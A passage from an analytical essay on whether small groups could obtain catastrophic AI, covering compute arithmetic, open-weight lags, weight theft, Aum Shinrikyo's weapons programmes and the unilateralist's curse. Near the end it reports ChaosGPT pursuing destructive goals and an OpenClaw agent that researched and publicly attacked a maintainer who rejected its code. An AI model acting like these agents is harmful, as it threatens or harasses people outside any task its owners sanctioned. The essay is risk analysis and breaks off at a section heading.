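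Cheaper training has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which also helps the developers with the largest budgets. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual who all keep their spending constant. As training gets cheaper, the large developer reaches a new capability first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large developer has reached further capabilities that the other two can't afford.

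There is evidence of both effects. Bernardi and colleagues cite figures showing that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024. Meanwhile, the leading developers have greatly increased their spending. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research institute's findings on AI trends.

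A company that wants to sell the best product cares mostly about the performance effect. The access effect matters more to a terrorist, who, as Toner pointed out, doesn't need the most advanced model. Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now adds little accuracy. If a harmful task has a ceiling like this, small actors will eventually do it as well as anyone.

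### How fast the requirement falls

Barnett reports estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to train a model of a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁵ a year from now at the lower rate, and less than 2 × 10²⁴ at the higher rate.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) collects the main estimates. Some are Ho's own, and others come from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and from Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty.

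| Estimate | Yearly fall in the training compute needed | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), initial training only | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher (2025), overall guess | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Ho (2026), overall guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach a given test score fell after a model first reached it. It fell by a factor of about 60 a year on a weighted average across scores, and the median was 16. This rate of catching up is what matters for a small group. It may well be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that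 the goal is possible and can use an existing model to produce training data for a smaller one, a method called distillation. In an early case that Ho describes, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3 per cent of the compute to train.

Scher's estimates are fragile because the rate for each score depends on a handful of models, and these rates range from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two wastefully trained models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, had produced the high average. When Scher left them out, the average was 44 times a year and the median was unchanged, and the critic withdrew the objection. Other objections still stand. Developers increasingly tune models to the tests, and newer models often reach their scores by "thinking" for longer,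 which moves some of the computation from training to use. Even so, the critic's own forecast for one score implied that the computation needed to reach it would fall by a factor of about 13 in a year.

Ho acknowledges that his 2024 estimate wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho also finds his current guess of a tenfold gain per year hard to reconcile with actual models. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should use compute about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs don't differ much. He suspects that much of the gain came from better training data, and that some improvements help only in very large training runs.

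### Sixteen chips against a frontier model

An example shows what these rates would mean. Suppose a group owns sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Some of that goes to waste while chips wait for data, so assume that the group achieves 40 per cent. Over a year of about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the total is

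16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP therefore requires 500 times as much compute as the group can supply. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, the gap closes after ln 500 / ln *g* years. The table below also covers two easier cases. In one, the group wants a model like Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026 that Epoch AI estimates took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. In the other, the group has a hundred times as many chips, which would have cost about $50 million in 2025.

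| Yearly fall in the requirement | 16 chips, 10²⁶ FLOP (gap of 500) | 16 chips, 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (gap of 29) | 1,600 chips, 10²⁶ FLOP (gap of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 years | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 times | 2.7 years | 1.5 years | 0.7 years |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |

These are the waits before a one-year training run would be enough, so the finished model would arrive a year later. Other reasonable assumptions change the waits only modestly. Scher and colleagues were more optimistic about the chips in their treaty. Their figures give a 200-fold gap, which would close in 4.8 years at the slow rate and 1.3 years at the fast one. If the computing power the group could buy for its money also doubled every two years, the 5.7-year wait would shrink to 4.3 years.

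The choice of compute target matters a good deal more. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a model that could cause a catastrophe. Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, though it labels both estimates speculative. Neither model has caused a catastrophe since its release in the summer of 2025, so 10²⁶ may be too low. A small group would also gain little by spending years training something like Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download. Training from scratch makes sense for such a group mainly if it wants a model it can't get from anyone else.

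Specialised models are an exception. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in under five hours. Pilz and colleagues worry that similar biological tools could help people make weapons, and a limit on general-purpose training would not cover those tools. But such a tool does only one job, and the group would still need suitable data, people who know biology, and a laboratory.

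### Do small groups get the same gains?

The example assumes that better methods help sixteen chips as much as they help sixteen thousand. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this is often untrue. They trained small language models, removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. All of them together, including the change from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, which almost all language models now use, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the gains overlapped. Earlier researchers had estimated a total gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

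Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. Extending these curves to the size of a notable model in 2023 gave a total gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from two changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain was only about 20 times. They conclude that better methods have benefited large developers far more than small ones.

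This is less reassuring than it sounds, because "small" here means very small. Sixteen H100s do 10¹⁶ FLOP in about two seconds, and in a year they do fifteen times the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP that the study takes as typical for a notable model in 2023. A group with sixteen chips therefore already gets nearly all of the gain from the Transformer. It would lose out only if the next big improvement worked best at 10²⁶ FLOP or more, which is possible but unknown.

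Applying the study's results to much larger training runs also requires a lot of extrapolation. Its largest runs used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷. The study did not test better data or the reasoning training that has driven much of the progress since 2023.

Its warning about forecasts is more widely useful. The efficiency of a current type of Transformer appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, simply because developers keep making it bigger, but shows no growth when measured against a plainer Transformer. A small group that already uses the newest published method needs improvements on that method, and a fast rate measured from an old starting point does not mean there will be any.

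### Spreading the work over many sites

A group without enough chips in one place might train a model on chips spread across many places. This is difficult because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and an internet connection is far slower than the links inside a data centre. Distributed training methods address this by having the sites communicate less often. Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups both keep publishing better methods.

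Decentralised projects have produced working models. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using computers on several continents. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took 6 × 10²² FLOP, which the sixteen H100s could perform in less than four months. Other groups have since trained larger models this way.

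Distributed training doesn't reduce the total computation required, though. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in a year would take 500 clusters of sixteen H100s, even if communication between them caused no loss of efficiency. That is 8,000 chips, or about $250 million at 2025 prices. A government or a rich company could manage this, and the chips would be fairly easy to lose track of. In the third quarter of 2026, a single supplier, Broadcom, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. But a small group can't afford 8,000 chips. It could ask volunteers to lend their computers, as some open projects do, but then it would have to recruit strangers for a plot that depends on secrecy.

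### Downloading a model

Most small groups have no reason to train a model, because they can download an open-weight one. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. That gap was about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag is somewhat longer for hacking, which matters more here than general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found it four to seven months behind. Earlier open models had been six to ten months behind. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but that the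 strongest closed American models were still significantly more capable.

Two things suggest that the true gap is wider than four months. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. This suggests that the developers of open models train partly to the public tests. Also, all these comparisons use closed models that companies have released or shown to testers. Open models are further behind the stronger models that companies keep to themselves.

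A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. A model from just before such a jump is only a few months older but much less dangerous. Still, the delay is short. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so no company can stop an attacker from using it by closing their account.

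Running the best open models takes powerful hardware. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of sixteen H100s. Newer chips have more memory, and a group could rent them for a few weeks, but the model won't run on a gaming computer.

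Smaller models can run on consumer hardware. Epoch AI's most recent estimate, from August 2025, was that a gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best in the world six to twelve months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 53 on a general index, and OpenAI's o1, from the previous December, scored 52. The small model did slightly worse on the three other tests in the comparison. Epoch AI adds that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag may be longer in practice. A longer lag would fit Toner's figure of a couple of years.

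A small group could also train a downloaded model further. In a year, the sixteen H100s could give Kimi K2.5 extra training equal to about 3 per cent of its original compute. That is plenty to teach it a specialist subject, but it is unlikely to make a model that is months behind the most advanced one.

### What small models are good for

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) looked at what criminals could do with models of under 30 billion parameters. Puri, of the research organisation RAND, collected test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then took real cases of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and fake sexual images, broke each into the texts, pictures and recordings it required, and measured the compute needed to generate them.

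Nearly all of the campaigns would run on ordinary consumer equipment. Ten V100s, an old Nvidia chip, would be enough for even the high estimates and would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. Legitimate work such as protein research and speech transcription needed more compute than any of the campaigns, so a compute limit low enough to stop the frauds would also stop much legitimate work.

Puri mostly assumed that the small models were good enough for the job, though he cites experiments that support this. In one, an open model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. So small groups can already do harm with cheap AI. But fraud and propaganda are far less severe than a global catastrophe, and his results don't show that the same computers could run a model able to cause one.

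### Leaks and theft

Theft is the only route that removes the lag completely, because the thief gets whatever the developer has. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves, all of them far better organised than a lone fanatic. But a small group could also get a model that someone else has stolen and then sold, posted online or lost control of.

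Bernardi and colleagues recall that in 2023 Meta offered its Llama model to researchers who applied for it, and that the weights were on the internet within a week. The episode shows how easily weights can leak once many people have a copy, but it is poor evidence about present security because Meta was not guarding Llama as a company would guard its best model today. If weights reached only a few people, Barnett thinks the authorities might stop them from spreading further, though they would struggle to confirm that they had succeeded.

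Outsiders can't easily judge how well the leading companies protect their weights, since a company that described its defences in detail would help attackers. Companies and their contractors left internet connections open by mistake in 2026, which is not encouraging. A similar mistake with stored weights might be impossible to undo. If companies keep their strongest models private because they consider them unsafe, those models will also be the ones most worth stealing.

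### Can AI replace the missing researchers?

A small group lacks top researchers as well as money and chips. Nearly all of the few hundred people who may be critical to frontier research already have well-paid jobs. Barnett worries that a model able to do AI research would make those people much less important, because anyone who could run it could improve training methods without a large training run.

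A rough calculation suggests that a small group could run a few hundred AI agents as research staff on sixteen H100s. Suppose an open model uses 50 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 10¹¹ FLOP. At a tenth of their full speed, the sixteen chips would produce about 16,000 tokens a second, enough for some 300 agents at 50 tokens a second each, provided the model fitted in memory. But this would leave no chips for experiments. If the group set aside half the chips for experiments, it could run about 150 agents, which would have to share the other eight H100s for their experiments.

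Whether this is a serious handicap depends on how much experiments matter. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a survey and some small tests by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. One reason, according to Gundlach and colleagues, is that an improvement that grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers with few chips may discard it. Other ideas look good in small runs but fail in large ones. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and has described many such ideas.

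Others expect automated research to move very fast anyway. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate about a 60 per cent chance that it would produce more than three years of progress in less than a year through better software alone, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten.

The disagreement is mainly about a number that economists of AI call the returns to research, *r*. If doubling all the research done so far makes software 2ʳ times as efficient, then progress keeps speeding up when *r* is above 1, because each gain in efficiency makes it possible to run more than enough AI researchers to produce the next. When *r* is below 1, progress gradually slows. According to Epoch AI, published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Ho thinks these estimates are biased downwards because they are based on software becoming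 only 3 times as efficient each year, but also biased upwards because they include gains that came from larger training runs rather than from researchers. He leans against an explosion but does not rule it out.

Even if Davidson and Houlden are right, small groups may not benefit most. The leading companies would have more and better AI researchers, and far more chips for experiments. A year of Anthropic's compute spending at its 2026 rate would buy about 80,000 sets of sixteen H100s at their 2025 price. AI staff would probably help a small group most with work that others have already done, such as setting up a training run with published methods, which takes skill but not much discovery. That help could turn a group with money but no expertise into a competent follower.

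### Catching up and getting ahead

A competent follower faces limits besides the number of chips it has, including data. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for their models, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. A small group can avoid most of this cost by distilling someone else's model. But Epoch AI notes that distillation makes an existing level of ability cheaper to reach without making a higher level possible.

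Secrecy is another limit. OpenAI published the design and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected new methods to spread mainly through leaks, employees who change jobs, and independent discovery. Secrecy slows followers down, but four months is a short delay, so either the secrets get out quickly or followers develop their own methods.

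This evidence applies to a small group that stays months or years behind the leaders and gains abilities that many other people also have. The danger depends on what those abilities are and whether the world used the interval to prepare. The evidence is much less relevant to Yudkowsky's early fear that a small team would find a new method and overtake everyone. Trends in the cost of known methods can't rule that out, because a new method that needs little compute wouldn't affect those trends until somebody used it.

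The history of the Transformer gives some idea of how likely a small group is to obtain a dangerous system. Its inventors worked at Google, but in 2017 they trained their best version on eight graphics processors in three and a half days, which plenty of small groups could have afforded. Finding out what the design could do then took several years and training runs thousands of times larger.

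## Who would do it, and how many would it take?

A small group that can obtain a dangerous AI system is a threat only if somebody in it wants a catastrophe or is willing to risk one. People who want one are rare, though nobody has counted them, and far more people are curious, careless or overconfident. The best-documented private group that set out to kill on a huge scale is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

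### Aum Shinrikyo

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the cult's weapons programmes from interviews and correspondence with its former leaders, some of them on death row. Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who later called himself Shoko Asahara, started Aum in the mid-1980s as a yoga school. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 4,000 members by 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995, with offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Several of Asahara's closest followers had science degrees.

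Aum's violence grew gradually. In 1988 its leaders secretly burned the body of a member who had drowned during a training exercise. They then killed a friend of his who wanted to leave, and later killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and baby son. In 1990 Aum spent about $7 million on a parliamentary election in which Asahara won 1,783 votes. He decided that the public was not worth saving and told his followers to obtain botulinum toxin, a nerve poison that bacteria produce.

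Aum's biological programme was large but failed. The cult brewed an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid in 1990 and sprayed it from trucks 20 to 40 times. Its targets included Narita airport, the parliament and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill or noticed. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1992 Aum switched to anthrax, and when it sprayed this in Tokyo in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell. The cult had used a harmless strain made for vaccinating animals. Its leaders apparently knew this and believed that their biologist had made the strain deadly.

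Aum's work on chemical weapons went better. Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist in the cult, searched the published literature and made a little of the nerve agent sarin within about a month. Aum then built a factory that was supposed to produce 70 tonnes. The building and its contents cost an estimated $30 million, and about 100 members worked there. The first edition of the study stated that the factory had made a small amount of sarin, but the second edition, *オウム真理教* (2012), concluded after more interviews that it had made none.

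All the sarin that Aum used came from laboratories. It killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 in Tokyo in March 1995. More than 6,000 people reported injuries after the Tokyo attack, though probably only a few hundred had serious physical ones. Aum had destroyed its stock of sarin in January 1995, after newspapers reported chemical traces near its compound. The death toll in Tokyo could have been far higher if the attackers had not had to use an impure batch made in a hurry.

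### Skill, secrecy and rank

Danzig argues in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that Aum succeeded with its chemical weapon but failed with its biological one because "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum's chief biologist, Seiichi Endo, had studied viruses and had little practical experience with bacteria. A chemist can also check a product within an hour, while testing a biological agent often takes animals and a lot of time, and Aum never really knew what was in its tanks.

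Bleek thinks Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had so many faults that fixing one would not have made it succeed. Even with a dangerous microbe, the cult would have struggled to grow it and spread it without infecting its own members. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, also stresses that Aum failed despite its money, dedicated staff and strong motivation.

Much of Aum's trouble came from its secrecy. It couldn't advertise for a bacteriologist as a company would, so it gave the job to whichever trusted believer seemed closest to qualified, and nobody outside the inner circle could tell the leaders what was going wrong. Rank made matters worse. Endo's programme survived its failures because he owed his position largely to his religious standing and his success at raising money. Tsuchiya was more skilled but too junior to insist on his own methods. An engineer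 warned that the first truck built to spray sarin would catch fire, but his superior ignored him, and it did so during the attack.

The police were very slow to suspect Aum, but even occasional attention from them badly disrupted its weapons work. In 1990, after officers arrested three leaders over a land purchase, the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid.

Danzig and colleagues conclude that apocalyptic groups can be dangerous even when they are badly run. Aum kept returning to its weapons after years of failure and improved some of its equipment each time. Its doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, believed the group was only a few years from mass production. Danzig and colleagues compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty.

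### Would AI have helped?

AI would have helped Aum most with expertise. A cult that cannot safely recruit a bacteriologist could ask a model running on its own computers, without telling anyone else its plans. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Models have improved a great deal since then.

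Good answers from an AI do not automatically make someone good at laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI models completed the main sequence, compared with 7 per cent of those who had only the internet, a difference small enough to be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices into capable virologists, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

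AI would have helped less with Aum's management problems. Asahara's deputies overruled people who told them what would go wrong. A leader who ignores an engineer can also ignore a chatbot, or keep rephrasing the question until he gets the answer he wants.

Aum's failure with biological weapons is also reassuring mainly about weapons that someone has to make in a laboratory. A software-only attack needs no cultures, sprayers or favourable wind, and a group that downloads a finished AI model doesn't have to build one. The attacker can test the attack on a private copy of the target system, find out quickly whether it works, and try again. In that respect, hacking with AI is closer to Aum's chemistry than to its biology.

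### How many people want mass death?

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would willingly destroy civilisation, a group he calls the "apocalyptic residual". That would be over 8,000 people today. His estimate is an educated guess, and a survey could not easily improve on it, because people planning mass murder have good reason to lie and others may claim such plans as a joke.

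Recorded attempts are much rarer. Bleek knew of only two efforts by non-state actors to make and spread biological weapons as an aerosol or to use anthrax. These were Aum's and the anthrax letters sent to American journalists and politicians in 2001. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior American figures had predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Roughly 25 years after Aum, no such attack had happened on the scale they feared. This supports Hanson's suspicion that people overrate villains.

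Attempts may be rare because few people are willing or because few of the willing are able. Suppose 8,000 people are willing. If one in 1,000 of them can obtain and operate a dangerous system, there are eight potential attackers. If AI becomes so easy to use that one in ten can, there are 800, even though no more people are willing. Bostrom adds that willingness may also grow after a first attack, because it would give others an obvious example to copy.

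The calculation assumes that people willing to cause such harm are as skilled as everybody else. They may well be less skilled, since hatred and delusion make it hard to finish a degree or keep a team together. But one skilled person can be enough. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines. He died before any trial. If the FBI was right, one trained insider did more harm than Aum's entire biological weapons programme. The equivalent in AI would be an employee with access to a leading company's unreleased model.

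### Can politics change the number?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković warns against thinking of the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people. He compares it to the richest 1 per cent, whose membership changes every year, and asks what experiences put somebody in it. His main answer is totalitarianism, by which he means both repressive governments and the ideologies behind them.

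Ćirković names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. As a young astrophysicist, she watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. Years later, having come to despise humanity, she answers a message from an alien civilisation and invites it to invade. Ćirković thinks totalitarian rule can push people towards the same contempt for humanity, or make them revel in destruction, like the Spanish fascists whose slogan was "Long live death!"

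Ćirković therefore objects to Bostrom's surveillance. If watching everybody to catch a few fanatics slowly turns governments into tyrannies, they may create more fanatics, which then seems to justify more surveillance. He would resist totalitarian movements and invest in deradicalisation (efforts to lead people out of extremist beliefs). He suspects that people who turned against the world because they hated tyranny may be easier to win back, since they began with a moral objection.

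A novel can illustrate this mechanism but can't show how common it is. Ye's chief ally in the same book is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. Aum grew up in a peaceful democracy, although its compounds were almost like small totalitarian states. When Nakagawa became depressed after helping to murder the lawyer's family, Asahara had him locked for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, with recorded sermons playing day and night. Nakagawa said that he trusted Asahara when he came out.

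Aum also complicates the advice on policing, because Japan's authorities gave religious groups a lot of freedom and the cult used it to build a weapons factory. But Ćirković's argument counts mainly against watching the whole population, which is very different from investigating one group whose critics keep disappearing.

### Setting an agent loose to see what happens

In April 2023 an anonymous user gave Auto-GPT, an early agent program, goals that included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The user named it ChaosGPT and let it act without asking for approval, despite the program's warning that this could be dangerous. ChaosGPT searched the web for powerful weapons, read about the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, and posted threats on Twitter. It also tried to recruit a second AI agent, which refused. Twitter suspended the account, and nothing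 else came of it.

Nobody knows whether the user was malicious, but a prank or a demonstration seems much more likely. The episode does show that somebody will type the instruction when doing so is easy and appears harmless, and it happened within days of Auto-GPT's public release. The same person might not have typed it into a system that could carry it out, but someone playing with a new model may not know whether it can.

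People have since given agents far more access for ordinary reasons. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, first under another name, in November 2025. It lets a language model run continuously on a person's computer and use their files, email and messaging accounts. Many users installed it, often with few restrictions, although its documentation warned that no set-up was perfectly secure. Within weeks an entrepreneur, Matt Schlicht, had opened Moltbook, a social network for such agents, and a security firm soon found that Moltbook's database was publicly accessible.

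In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the library, rejected it, the agent researched him and published an article attacking his character. Its owner later came forward anonymously, described the project as a social experiment, and said they had supervised the agent very little. The harm was small, and the owner seems to have wanted to see what a new tool could do, not to hurt anyone.

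Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, finds a similar temptation among scientists. He uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, hugely destructive methods that almost nobody could control, and admits that he is tempted to prove that one exists. He quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson on "the glitter of nuclear weapons", which Dyson found irresistible as a scientist. Nielsen also suspects that early warnings about dangerous AI added to the threat by attracting people who wanted power and went on to found leading AI companies.

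### People who would welcome an AI successor

A few well-known thinkers believe that AI should, or inevitably will, take over from humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it. The writer Daniel Faggella asks what would make an AI a "worthy successor", one so valuable that humanity could gladly let it decide the future.

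Holding such a view is very different from intending to hurt anyone. Moravec pictured something like children who outgrow their parents. Faggella wants international coordination partly because he doubts that an AI built in a hurry would be a worthy successor. Someone who cares about the quality of the successor has a strong reason to oppose a crude system that would kill everyone and then do nothing of value.

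Still, the belief that replacing humanity would be progress can matter to the threat model. Most builders would stop if they expected their system to replace humanity. A builder who holds this belief lacks that reason to stop, and may accept on everyone's behalf a risk that others would refuse. It is unknown how many people in a position to build such a system think this way.

### The unilateralist's curse

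Good intentions do not solve the problem when many people can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want the best for everyone, and who can each take a step that affects the rest. If each follows their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good for the group, because only the most optimistic member has to favour it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

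Suppose that an AI project is dangerous, and that each team able to carry it out has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If *n* teams judge independently, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 10 per cent with one team, 41 per cent with five, and 88 per cent with 20, even though no team has become less careful. To bring the risk with 20 teams back to 10 per cent, each would have to cut its error rate to about 0.5 per cent.

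Real teams would not judge independently, because they read the same papers and use the same safety tests. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance that somebody goes ahead would stay at 10 per cent however many teams there were. Suppose instead that there is a 5 per cent chance that something misleads every team at once, and the rest of each team's 10 per cent comes from its own errors. With twenty teams, the chance that somebody goes ahead would then be 68 per cent. Shared mistakes therefore reduce the curse, but they also mean that no team will notice what the others have missed.

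Bostrom and colleagues recommend a degree of conformity. Someone who is alone in favouring a risky step should treat the others' reluctance as evidence against it, and should pool information with them or defer to a group decision. This could work well among AI laboratories that know of one another. It is harder for a small team working in secret, which may not know that five others have already rejected the same idea.

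A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who act without society's consent mostly do good. The objection has some merit, because requiring everyone to agree would have blocked many useful inventions and much honest dissent. But society can usually withdraw a bad product or ignore a bad book. The argument for conformity is strongest where a mistake would be enormous and permanent, as the threat model assumes.

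### What halving the attempts would achieve

Conformity does nothing about malicious builders, so governments might try to reduce their number. Whether this helps depends heavily on how often attempts succeed. Suppose the world faces ten attempts on average over some period, each independent of the others and certain to cause a catastrophe. The chance that none occurs is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000, so the risk of catastrophe is 99.995 per cent. Preventing half of the attempts would be extraordinarily difficult, and would reduce the risk only to 1 − e⁻⁵, or 99.3 per cent.

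Those assumptions are extreme, and the result changes a lot when they are relaxed.

| Assumption | Risk with 10 expected attempts | Risk with 5 expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and every attempt succeeds | 99.995% | 99.3% |
| Every attempt succeeds, but they come in batches of five from the same group | 86% | 63% |
| Independent, and each has a 10% chance of success | 63% | 39% |
| Independent, and each has a 1% chance of success | 9.5% | 4.9% |
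| A 10% chance that the method works for everyone, and otherwise it works for no one | 10.0% | 9.9% |

If each attempt has only a 1 per cent chance of success, halving the number of attempts nearly halves the risk, so the kind of deradicalisation Ćirković wants would be well worth funding. Police also have a better chance of preventing attempts when one group makes several. About a dozen people carried out Aum's crimes on the orders of one man, and arresting him in 1989 might have prevented nearly all of them.

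In the last row of the table, the risk is fairly low, but preventing half of the attempts still achieves almost nothing, because the harm depends on whether the method works, not on whether five or ten attackers try it. Aum's biological attacks failed because the method didn't work. Nakagawa remarked that one could count the sprayings of 1990 as 20 to 40 attacks, as a single series, or as none, because the liquid contained no working toxin. Forty more trucks of it would have hurt nobody, though one truck might have been enough if the toxin had worked.

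## Could defenders with better AI stop one hostile system?

If a group got hold of a dangerous AI system, many other AI systems would be stronger, and most of their owners would want to stop the attack. The argument's fourth premise, that one such system is enough for a catastrophe, assumes that these defenders would fail. Most of the evidence on whether they would fail is about people who use AI as a tool. Much less of it is about an AI that attacks without anyone directing it, which is the case that worries the pessimists most.

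### The head start

Pilz and colleagues make the optimistic argument that large developers, who usually reach new abilities first, can use the time before smaller groups catch up to prepare defences. By the time a small group has a model that can find flaws in a bank's software, the bank could already have used a large developer's model to find and fix them.

Large developers can also run many more copies of their models, which helps even when better models stop making much difference. For example, even if the best possible program for spotting forged messages is hardly better than a cheap one, a defender with enough chips can run thousands of copies and check every message.

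The gap between the attacker's AI and the defenders' should be widest when the attacker is an individual, because authoritarian states and irresponsible companies can afford models much closer to the best. So the head-start argument is strongest against the small actors in this threat model, unless they have stolen a leading developer's model.

However, defenders may not be allowed to use their advantage. Pilz and colleagues note that a defensive AI might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act there without human approval. Protecting people from manipulation by AI might mean monitoring their private messages. Developers may also have no commercial reason to build such defences, in which case governments would have to pay for them.

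The argument also assumes that developers can control their best models. A model that is hard to control is hard to use for defence, and developers who slow down to make their models safe lose some of their lead. If the insiders who described the leading companies' unreleased models in November 2026 were right, this is now a practical problem. The defenders' advantage depends on how far the strongest model they dare to use is ahead of the attacker's, which may be less than the frontier's lead over the attacker.

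### More effort can help the attacker first

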